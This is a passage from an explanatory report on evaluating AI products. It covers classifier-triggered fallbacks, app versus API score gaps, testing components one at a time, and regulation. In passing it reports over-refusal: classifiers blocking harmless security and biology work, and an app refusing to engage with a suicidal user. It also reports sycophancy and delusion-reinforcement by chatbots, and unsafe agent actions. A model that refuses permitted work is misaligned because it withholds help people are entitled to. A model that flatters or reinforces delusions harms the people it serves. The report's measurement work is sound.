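The evaluators also ran GPT-5.5, which never switched to Opus, so its results help check for the selection effect. GPT-5.5 passed 23.8% of the tasks that Fable finished alone and 24.0% overall. It must therefore have passed about 24% to 25% of the diverted tasks, whether they made up 15% or 35% of the total, so they were no harder for it than the others. This suggests that Fable's lower pass rate on the diverted tasks came mainly from the switch to Opus, which passed only 15.8% of the undiverted tasks. The inference is not certain, because the diverted tasks might still have been harder for Fable.

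Any tester can add this check by running one model, with no switching, on all the tasks and splitting its results into the same two groups. The fallback model is the best choice because the tester can also compare its score with Fable's on the undiverted tasks to see how much Fable adds.

### How often the model switched

The share of fallbacks in a benchmark run depends on the benchmark's subject, and can be well below or well above Anthropic's launch figure of under 5% of sessions.

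| Test | Model | Share with a fallback |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA (office work) | Fable 5 | 2% of tasks |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Fable 5 | About 8% of tasks |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | Fable 5 | 9% of tasks |
| ProgramBench | Fable 5 | 100% of tasks |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Fable 5.1 | About 4% of output tokens |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Fable 5.1 | 8.6% of tasks |
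| SRE Bench | Fable 5.1 | 74.4% of tasks |

The figure for office work comes from Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5* (2026). The figure for output tokens comes from the company's September report on Fable 5.1 (Artificial Analysis, 2026), which scored the new model at 66.

The 8% for Fable 5 and the 4% for Fable 5.1 are shares of different things, tasks and text, so they don't show that fallbacks became half as common. Suppose a model works on ten tasks of 10,000 tokens each, and a fallback model takes over one of them after 6,000 tokens. The fallback took part in 10% of the tasks but wrote only 4% of the tokens.

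Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* labels the entry "Default Fallback" and gives a score of 65. Artificial Analysis doesn't appear to have published a fallback share for this model, so it is hard to judge how much of the score belongs to the fallback models. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, many flagged queries on cybersecurity and biology still go to less capable models.

The harness also affects the fallback share. On one of LatchBio's benchmarks, Fable 5.1 refused 49.3% of the time in the Pi harness and 16.8% of the time in Claude Code, but Opus 5 had refused more often in Claude Code on all the benchmarks outside biosecurity. A fallback share measured in one harness is therefore a poor guide to the share in another, even for the same tasks.

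### Switches in the middle of a task

More than one model works on many of the diverted tasks. On LatchBio's biosecurity benchmarks, most refusals came almost at once, so the request itself probably triggered the classifier. On its other benchmarks, most came after Fable had started its analysis. In the median case, Fable had run four commands and written about 1,900 tokens. In 40% of these later refusals, it had opened a file of biological data, which may have triggered the classifier.

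If Opus takes over at that point, a correct result could depend more on Fable's first steps or on Opus's last ones. Vals AI's term "fallback-assisted" fits these cases better than "answered by Opus". $B$ also isn't the score Opus would get alone, because Opus might benefit from Fable's good start or continue from a mistake Fable made. A tester can get some idea of which effect is present by running Opus from the beginning on the same tasks and separating tasks that switched immediately from those that switched later.

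These switches are easy to miss. When Fable 5 ran in Claude Code, the harness recorded the change of model in a separate log event, not in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to find the tasks that had used Opus.

Switches also affect the cost. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* reports that a full run of the Intelligence Index cost $9,940 with Fable 5 and $4,970 with Opus 4.8, and that rerouted requests still count towards the bill. Suppose a task costs $3.00 on Fable and $1.50 on Opus, and the product switches from Fable to Opus halfway. The total is about $2.25 if Opus can build on Fable's work and $3.00 if it has to start again. Either way, the customer pays more than if Opus had done the whole task. For work that nearly always triggers the classifiers, choosing Opus directly is cheaper and probably no worse.

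### When the classifiers change and the name doesn't

Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June because of US export controls and re-released it in July with the stricter cybersecurity classifier. Mercor, which runs the APEX benchmarks of professional work, then retested it. Its score on APEX-SWE, which covers software engineering, fell from about 65.5% to 54.8%, according to Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed*.

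| Test | June | July |
|---|---|---|
| APEX-SWE, Integration | 61.33% | 59.33% |
| APEX-SWE, Observability | 69.67% | 50.33% |
| APEX-Agents | 43.6% | 43.3% |

Nearly all the loss was in Observability, where the model must find faults from a running system's logs and measurements. Such work can look like an attacker's reconnaissance. On APEX-Agents, which covers law, banking and consulting, Fable solved 243 of 480 tasks, compared with 246 in June, according to Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026). Mercor blames the new classifier for the drop in Observability. It infers this from the pattern of scores, since its comparison includes no count of fallbacks, but a general decline in the model would probably have affected the other tests too.

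The benchmark BridgeBench was also rerun in July, when users were complaining that Fable had got worse. According to paddo, the rerun showed that Fable's weights had not changed and that a classifier was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. This account includes no scores, so Mercor's results are better evidence of the size of the effect.

Fable's June GPQA score of 55.56% is probably too low now, because the biology classifier changed in August. Anthropic also reports that the cybersecurity safeguards on Fable 5.1 block 60% fewer harmless requests. In tests by the developers of the web framework Ruby on Rails (2026), Fable 5 failed all three attempts at a task worded like a report from a security test, while Fable 5.1 fixed every problem in the same report. This is only an example, with three runs per task, but it shows how the wording of a harmless task can lower a score.

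A developer's own figures can already be out of date at launch. In a footnote, Anthropic attributes the Terminal-Bench gap to "earlier, less precise" safeguards, so the product customers received may have performed better than the table shows.

Benchmarks change as well. Artificial Analysis scored Fable 5 at 64.9 in June and, after revising its index, at 62 in September. In October Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt the index again, adding two benchmarks and removing three. Fable 5.2's score of 65 on the new version therefore doesn't mean it is worse than Fable 5.1, which scored 66 on the old one. The costs aren't comparable either. Fable 5.1 cost $3.76 per task on the old index, and Fable 5.2 cost $26.54 on the new one despite its lower prices per token.

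### The product's score and the model's

*Claude's Benchmark Problems* argues that testers should report what a developer can count on in practice as well as a model's peak score. A score without the classifiers describes a version the public can't use. This argument is convincing for someone deciding whether to buy access to Fable, and the blended score is the right starting point if they plan to use the fallback.

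But a blended score applies only to work that triggers the classifiers about as often as the benchmark does. Suppose an engineering team's tasks resemble those in SRE Bench, except that only 20% of them cause a fallback. Using the separate scores for Fable 5.1, the team could expect to solve 0.8 × 41.8% + 0.2 × 16.4%, or about 37%, instead of the published 22.9%. The team needs the separate scores to make this estimate, which is rough because its flagged tasks may differ from the benchmark's.

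The core model's own ability matters for safety because classifiers can fail, attackers look for ways around them, and vetted organisations can use Mythos without some of them. If researchers used Fable's blended scores to judge how dangerous the weights were, the safeguards would hide the ability they need to measure. For each evaluation, Anthropic therefore chooses Mythos 5.1 to learn what the model can do or Fable 5.1 to learn what the public will experience.

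The delivered product needs its own safety tests too, because a fallback can make some results worse in ways that a test of the core model alone would miss. Anthropic ran about 720 simulated investigations of each model with the safeguards on. Fable 5.1 with fallbacks behaved slightly worse than Mythos 5.1 because the fallback models answered some requests that Mythos would have refused. Anthropic notes that the fallback models are also less capable of helping with anything harmful.

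Anthropic's capability results also use more than one scoring rule. On OSWorld and AutomationBench, which test computer use and office automation, Fable 5.1 scored zero on any task in which the safeguards intervened. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Opus 4.8 took over the flagged tasks, according to paddo. Both rules are defensible, but readers comparing the scores need to know which rule applies to each.

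### What a results table should contain

The table below reports an invented test in which every flagged request went to Opus 4.8. It includes Opus's results on the same tasks, split into the same two groups. Opus also does worse on the tasks where the model switched, so the fall from 80% to 50% is at least partly because those tasks are harder.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Model requested, reasoning effort and test date | Fable 5.2, max, December 1, 2026 |
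| Harness and its version | Claude Code, with the version number |
| Access level and safeguards | General access, safeguards as of the test date |
| Fallback setting | On, to Opus 4.8 |
| Tasks and runs | 200 tasks, one run each |
| Tasks that switched | 30 (15%), of which 12 after Fable had started work |
| Output tokens from the fallback model | 9% |
| Score counting fallback answers | 75.5% (151 of 200), ±6 points |
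| Score counting switched tasks as failures | 68.0% (136 of 200) |
| Score on tasks Fable finished alone | 80.0% (136 of 170) |
| Score on switched tasks | 50.0% (15 of 30) |
| Opus 4.8 alone, on the tasks Fable finished | 70.0% (119 of 170) |
| Opus 4.8 alone, on the switched tasks | 46.7% (14 of 30) |
| Cost per task, including Fable's work before a switch | $3.10 |

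## Testing the whole system and tracing a difference to its cause

Separate scores for Fable and its fallback cover only part of a product. Its answers can also depend on memory, the conversation so far and search results, and each of these can change the effect of the others. A developer can test each one alone, find little wrong, and still release a product that gives bad advice when they are combined.

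### Designing the test

A useful test starts with a claim that could turn out to be false, such as "on the paid plan, with default settings, no more than 5% of conversations about medicines contain harmful advice." "The assistant is safe" is too vague. The tester should define "harmful" before reading any answers.

The tester then defines the system being tested. For a chat product, this means the plan, region, app version, selected model, reasoning effort, memory setting, tools and connected accounts. If the company changes one of these during the test, the results from before and after the change come from different systems and need separate scores.

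Test conversations should resemble real ones, including vague first messages and details that arrive late. Because dangerous conversations are rare, testers often include extra ones and then have to weight the results to match real use. Suppose 2% of real conversations are high-risk but half of the test conversations are. If the product fails in 20% of the high-risk conversations and 1% of the others, it fails in 10.5% of test conversations but only about 1.4% of real ones. The tester should also report the 20% rate, because readers can't tell from the overall average how often the product fails in high-risk conversations.

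Different conversations tell the tester more than repeats of the same ones. If the tester runs $m$ conversations $k$ times each, the standard error of the failure rate is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_b^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{mk}}$$

Here $\sigma_b$ is how much the failure rate varies between conversations, and $\sigma_w$ is how much results vary between runs of the same conversation. Suppose a product fails 20% of the time on average and $\sigma_b$ is 30 percentage points, which makes $\sigma_w^2$ 0.07. Running 900 conversations once gives a standard error of 1.3 points. Running 30 conversations 30 times produces as many answers but gives a standard error of 5.5 points. Some repeats are still needed to measure how consistent the product is.

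The accounts need to be in a known state, either blank or with a memory profile that the tester has built and checked, as in the paired memory tests. The tester then runs the conversations through the interface that customers use. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) did this carefully in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*. They used a fresh browser profile for each run and a new chat for each question. Their software waited until every session was ready, then sent the same question to the apps and the APIs within seconds, so that a model update was unlikely to affect only one side. They removed formatting from the answers and graded them all with the same program. When they checked 1,280 grades by hand, 98.7% were right.

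To stay within the companies' limits, they sent at most 150 queries every three hours. At that rate, 900 one-message conversations take 18 hours. The companies' terms may also restrict automated browsing, so a tester may need permission or have to type the messages by hand.

The tester should record the settings, the product version and the reported model for every run, and repeat the test on the schedule suggested earlier. Even if none of $n$ independent conversations fails, the true failure rate could be as high as about $3/n$, at a 95% confidence level. For 900 conversations, that is 0.33%, or about 3,300 failures a day in a product with a million conversations a day. OpenAI added a similar caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publishing it, writing that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

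### Consumer apps compared with the API

Researchers usually test models through the API because it is cheaper and easier to automate. Wang and colleagues tested whether the results also apply to consumer apps by putting questions from nine benchmarks to seven chat systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and to the closest matching models in the API. They asked each question five times in the app and five times through the API between March and May 2026, with memory off and, where possible, tools off.

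The systems scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average through the API than in the app (95% confidence interval: 1.2 to 5.6 points). All seven did worse in the app, by 1.9 to 4.6 points. The largest drop, for GPT-5.4 Thinking, was about as big as the average difference between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 through the API. The apps were also slightly less consistent when the researchers repeated a question.

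Some individual gaps were much larger. On WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 94.0% through the API and 75.0% in the app. On a sycophancy test where higher is better, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 72.6% through the API and 44.2% in the app. But GPT-5.3 Instant did better in the app on a test of social bias, scoring 93.9% compared with 91.5% through the API.

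The models also ranked differently in the apps than through the API. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.52, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The correlation was 0.11 on a general-knowledge test where all the systems scored about the same, and 0.96 on a harder test where scores ran from about 12% to 63%. API results are therefore a reasonable guide to which of two models will do better in an app when their scores are far apart, but a poor guide when their scores are close.

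Wang and colleagues tried to reproduce the apps' behaviour through the API. Adding publicly circulated copies of the apps' system prompts made the API about as inconsistent as the apps, but barely changed the accuracy gap. Changing the temperature had no significant effect, and changing the reasoning effort mattered in only one of eight comparisons. The gap could come from a part of the app that outsiders can't see, or from the app and the API running different versions of the model. OpenAI says in a footnote to *GPT-6 Astra* that the GPT-5.6 Sol in ordinary ChatGPT chats differs slightly from the API model of the same name.

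The gap can be larger for dangerous requests. In *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked five models 30 questions about suicide, each 100 times through the API and 100 times in the app. Clinicians had rated the questions by how risky a direct answer would be. The models answered the riskiest group of questions directly 24.8% of the time through the API and 4.6% of the time in the app. The table shows the share of direct answers to all 30 questions, calculated from the study's published counts.

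| Model | API | App |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.5% | 68.8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 81.7% | 47.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80.0% | 55.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 71.0% | 76.7% |
| GPT-5.3 | 66.7% | 62.5% |

A lower share of direct answers isn't always safer. When someone who reported suicidal thoughts asked for advice, Grok answered directly in all 100 API runs and none of the app runs. A direct answer to that question would usually include a crisis line, so the app's refusal to engage may be the worse response.

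The study also shows why a tester needs many different questions. The riskiest group contained only six questions, and all 743 direct API answers in that group came from three of them. The 100 repeats measure the models' responses to those six questions precisely but provide little evidence of how the models would respond to a different question.

Longer conversations can give different results again. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a user with conspiratorial or delusional ideas in 56 conversations of 20 turns. Research assistants pasted the simulated user's messages into ChatGPT, and software sent them to the matching API models. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as reinforcing delusions, through the API as in the app, while GPT-5 behaved slightly worse in the app. Each combination of model and interface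 had only 14 conversations and the graders agreed only moderately, so the large difference for GPT-4o is more convincing than the small one for GPT-5.

These studies turned memory off or used temporary chats. For *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) instead asked 800 people to paste questions into their own ChatGPT or Gemini accounts. On a question about recommended companies, 93% of API answers named Tesla, compared with 35% of answers in people's accounts. The study can't separate the effect of memory from other differences between the apps and the API, and its models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are old.

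The measured gap between an app and its API can depend on the grader. Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Standards*, sent 100 sensitive statements to ChatGPT and Gemini. With GPT-4o as the judge, both apps moderated 18% of their answers, compared with 13% for ChatGPT and 9% for Gemini through the API. A classifier trained to recognise moderated text put the rates at 82% for the apps and 58% for the API. Both methods showed more moderation in the apps, but neither gives a reliable rate.

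An API-only audit is therefore good evidence for a developer who builds on that API with similar settings, but weak evidence about the company's own app. Subtracting 3.4 points would not correct for the difference, because the gap between the API and the app varies in size and direction. An auditor can instead run a large test through the API and repeat a random part of it in the app, which takes less work than testing everything in the app. The auditor can then compare the paired answers to measure the gap for that product and that kind of question.

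Cantor and colleagues suggest that companies offer a stable API endpoint that behaves like the consumer product. This would help, but testers would still have to check it against the app. Kirgis and colleagues used two API models that OpenAI had described as the ones in ChatGPT, and the API results still differed from the app's.

### Changing one component at a time

When two versions of a product give different results, the tester should first repeat the conversations to confirm that the difference is real, then check which model answered. Once both are settled, the tester should change one component and keep everything else the same.

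| Component | What to change | Can an outsider do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Router | Send every request to one named model | Yes, if the menu offers that model |
| Reasoning effort | Fix it at one level | In many products |
| System prompt | Remove it or restore the old version | Roughly, by adding a published prompt to API requests |
| Memory | Use a blank account or a temporary chat | Yes |
| Conversation history | Ask in a new conversation | Yes |
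| Tools | Turn them off or replay recorded results | They can often turn tools off, but can't replay results |
| Safety classifier | Have it record flags without acting on them | No |
| Core model | Restore the previous weights | Only if the API still offers them |

Making each swap in both directions helps. Suppose answers got worse after an update that changed the system prompt and the search tool. The tester can put the new prompt into the old product and the old prompt into the new one. If the first swap makes the old product worse and the second fixes the new one, the prompt is very probably the cause. If only one swap has an effect, the prompt probably matters only in combination with something else, such as the new search tool.

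### When the effects don't add up

In a hypothetical test of an assistant that answers questions about medicines, a tester turns memory and tools on and off separately. The table shows how many conversations contain harmful advice.

| | Tools off | Tools on |
|---|---|---|
| Memory off | 4% | 5% |
| Memory on | 6% | 12% |

Memory alone adds 2 percentage points and tools alone add 1, so the product with both should give harmful advice in 7% of conversations if the effects simply add up. The actual rate is 12%. The difference is the interaction:

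$$I = p_{\text{both}} - p_{\text{memory}} - p_{\text{tools}} + p_{\text{neither}} = 12 - 6 - 5 + 4 = 5 \text{ points}$$

Multiplying the effects instead of adding them doesn't explain the result either. Memory alone makes harmful advice 1.5 times as common and tools alone make it 1.25 times as common, which would give a combined rate of 7.5%.

With an interaction this large, the harm memory causes depends on whether tools are on. Turning memory on adds 2 points if tools are off and 7 if they are on. An engineer who adds memory first and tools second would therefore blame tools for 6 of the 8 extra points, while one who adds them in the opposite order would blame memory for 7. Publishing all four rates is clearer, and also shows that turning off memory would lower the rate to 5% and turning off tools would lower it to 6%.

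The rates don't show how memory and tools combine to cause harm. Suppose memory contains a note that the user thinks warnings about drug interactions are exaggerated. The note might lead the model to search for pages that agree with the user, or affect how it reads the pages it finds. A developer can tell which is happening by leaving memory on but replacing each search result with the one recorded when memory was off. If the rate of harmful advice falls to about 7%, the note mainly affects the search, and if it stays near 12%, the note mainly affects how the model reads the results.

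OpenAI reported that the same safeguard had very different effects on two models. It tested computer-using agents on tasks chosen to provoke unsafe behaviour, with and without AutoReview, an automated check that can deny an agent's actions. Lower rates are better.

| Model | Without AutoReview | With AutoReview | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22.0% | 4.3% | −17.7 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.4% | 1.8% | −0.6 points |

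AutoReview removed about 80% of Sol's failures but only 25% of Astra's, possibly because Astra already avoids the failures that are easiest to catch. A developer who had tested AutoReview only with Sol would greatly overestimate how much it helps Astra. Someone who tested only the finished products would see a 2.5-point gap between the models and miss the 19.6-point gap without the safeguard.

Five components that can each be on or off give 32 combinations. A tester can start with the 16 that have an odd number of components on, which include the complete product. These are enough to estimate the effect of each component and of each pair, as long as combinations of three or more have no extra effect of their own.

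### How many conversations the test needs

A tester needs about 900 conversations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 80% and 85% at the 5% significance level. This figure comes from the same formula as the sample sizes for detecting a fault in a running system.

Detecting an interaction takes four times as many conversations as detecting a simple difference of the same size, because an interaction is a difference between two differences and its estimate contains the random error of four groups instead of two. To detect an interaction of 5 points at similar success rates, the tester needs about 1,800 conversations in each group, or 7,200 in total. An interaction of 2.5 points would need about 29,000 in total.

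The medicine example needs fewer conversations, about 780 in each group or 3,100 in total, because rates close to zero vary less by chance. With only 200 in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the interaction would run from about −2 to 12 points, so the tester couldn't tell whether memory and tools make each other's effects worse.

### Whether to test the model or the system

In *AI safety is not a model property* (AI as Normal Technology, 2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that most questions about safety make sense only for a particular use. For example, a phishing email can look like any other request to click a link before a deadline. The malicious part is on the linked page, which the model never sees, so a model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. They conclude that defences against misuse should mainly be outside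 the model, for example in email scanners.

Their argument depends on how much information the model has about the request. It is strongest for ordinary text that someone can later misuse, and they accept exceptions such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them. They also say it applies less strongly to failures such as bias and accidents. The application layer can sometimes supply information that the request's text lacks, as when Anthropic verifies that an account belongs to a biology laboratory.

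Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, reach a similar conclusion from the history of testing cars and medicines. Drug companies test a medicine before selling it, but some side effects appear only after many people have taken it, so doctors and patients keep reporting problems. Weidinger and colleagues want AI developers to also monitor products after release and use what they learn to improve pre-release tests. For instance, if users often misunderstand code that works correctly, the next benchmark should also test whether the code is easy to read. The paper cites a December 2023 count in which fewer than 6% of generative AI evaluations took account of how people interact with the AI.

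*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, objects to ruling out safety measures either in the model or outside it. Some work best in the model, and others in the product or the setting where people use it.

Testing core models also remains useful in practice, because many companies build on the same weights and most of them don't have the original developer's safeguards. Cantor and colleagues give the example of a child who tells a video game character about suicidal thoughts. If the game's developer has added no protection, the child gets the API's behaviour, and researchers would learn little about it by testing ChatGPT or Claude's app. Core-model tests also show how much harm a failed safeguard could allow.

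Product tests also go out of date quickly. Kirgis and colleagues compared their October 2025 results for GPT-5's API with an earlier test from August. In August, harmful behaviour was about ten times as common as helpful behaviour, and by October the ratio had roughly reversed. The API endpoint's name stayed the same, so even a result obtained through the API lasts only if the weights and settings stay fixed.

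OpenAI's cybersecurity tests show why it is useful to test a model both with and without its production safeguards. Without them, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. That score matters to someone deciding how well to protect the model's weights. A security team deciding whether to buy access needs to know that the version OpenAI launched refuses to write even a proof-of-concept attack.

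The disagreement is therefore mostly about what a published result means and where testers should spend their money. A company that calls its product safe needs evidence about that product, while one that releases weights or sells API access needs evidence about the model under the least protective settings it allows.

### Models and systems in the EU AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models and AI systems. A general-purpose model can do a wide range of tasks, and companies can build it into many products. According to the Act's introductory text, a model isn't an AI system by itself and becomes part of one when someone adds other components, such as a user interface. This is close to the difference between a core model and a product like ChatGPT.

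| Who | Main duties that concern testing |
|---|---|
| Developer of a general-purpose model (with exemptions for some open models) | Document the model and its evaluation results, and tell companies that build on it what it can and can't do |
| Developer of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Also evaluate the model, including by simulating attacks, and assess and reduce risks on a large scale |
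| Provider of a high-risk AI system | Test the system against measures and thresholds set in advance, and monitor it after release |
| Provider of an ordinary chatbot | Make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, but no general duty to test the whole product |

The Act presumes that a model may pose systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ computing operations. High-risk systems include many used for hiring, marking exams and sorting emergency patients. The duties for these systems take effect later than those for models.

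A company can become responsible for a high-risk system without training a model. If it turns a general-purpose chatbot into a tool for ranking job applicants, it normally takes on the duties of a provider and has to test the tool as a whole. A good evaluation from the model's developer isn't enough, because it doesn't cover the company's prompt, stored data or tools. The Act also requires companies that supply components for a high-risk system to agree in writing what information and technical access they will give the provider.

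These rules don't fully cover an ordinary consumer chatbot. The developer of a powerful model must consider large-scale risks from its use, which can include risks that arise in products. But the Act doesn't specifically require anyone to compare the chatbot with the API, or to test memory and tools together. A rise in harmful medicine advice from 7% to 12% might not count as a systemic risk, although other laws, such as those on medical devices, could apply.

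### What developers disclose about their products

Companies publish more about their models than about the software around them. Cantor and colleagues note that Anthropic and xAI publish system prompts for their consumer chatbots, while OpenAI and Meta don't. A published prompt may also be incomplete, as Claude's is.

The GPT-5 system card describes what information the router used and how OpenAI trained it, but mostly reports test results for the fast and reasoning models separately. To calculate ChatGPT's overall score from those results, a reader would also need to know how often the router sent each kind of request to each model.

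The card gives more detail on tools. OpenAI measured factual errors with web browsing on and off, because ChatGPT has browsing on by default while many developers use the API without it. A developer can therefore choose the result that matches their product.

The same card compares a prepared test of sycophancy with measurements from real use. On a fixed set of messages, the fast GPT-5 model's sycophancy score was 64% lower than GPT-4o's. In early trials with real users, sycophantic answers became 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users, so the prepared test predicted the improvement fairly well. Together, the two results are stronger evidence about the product than the prepared test alone, though the company called the measurements from real use preliminary.

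OpenAI ran its GPT-6 Astra evaluations through the API or in a research environment, and says ChatGPT's answers may differ slightly because of its system prompt and tools. The published scores are the highest the model achieved at any level of reasoning effort, so a customer who uses a lower level may get worse results.

Figures for memory are harder to find. OpenAI gave none when it said that memory had sometimes made GPT-4o's sycophancy worse.
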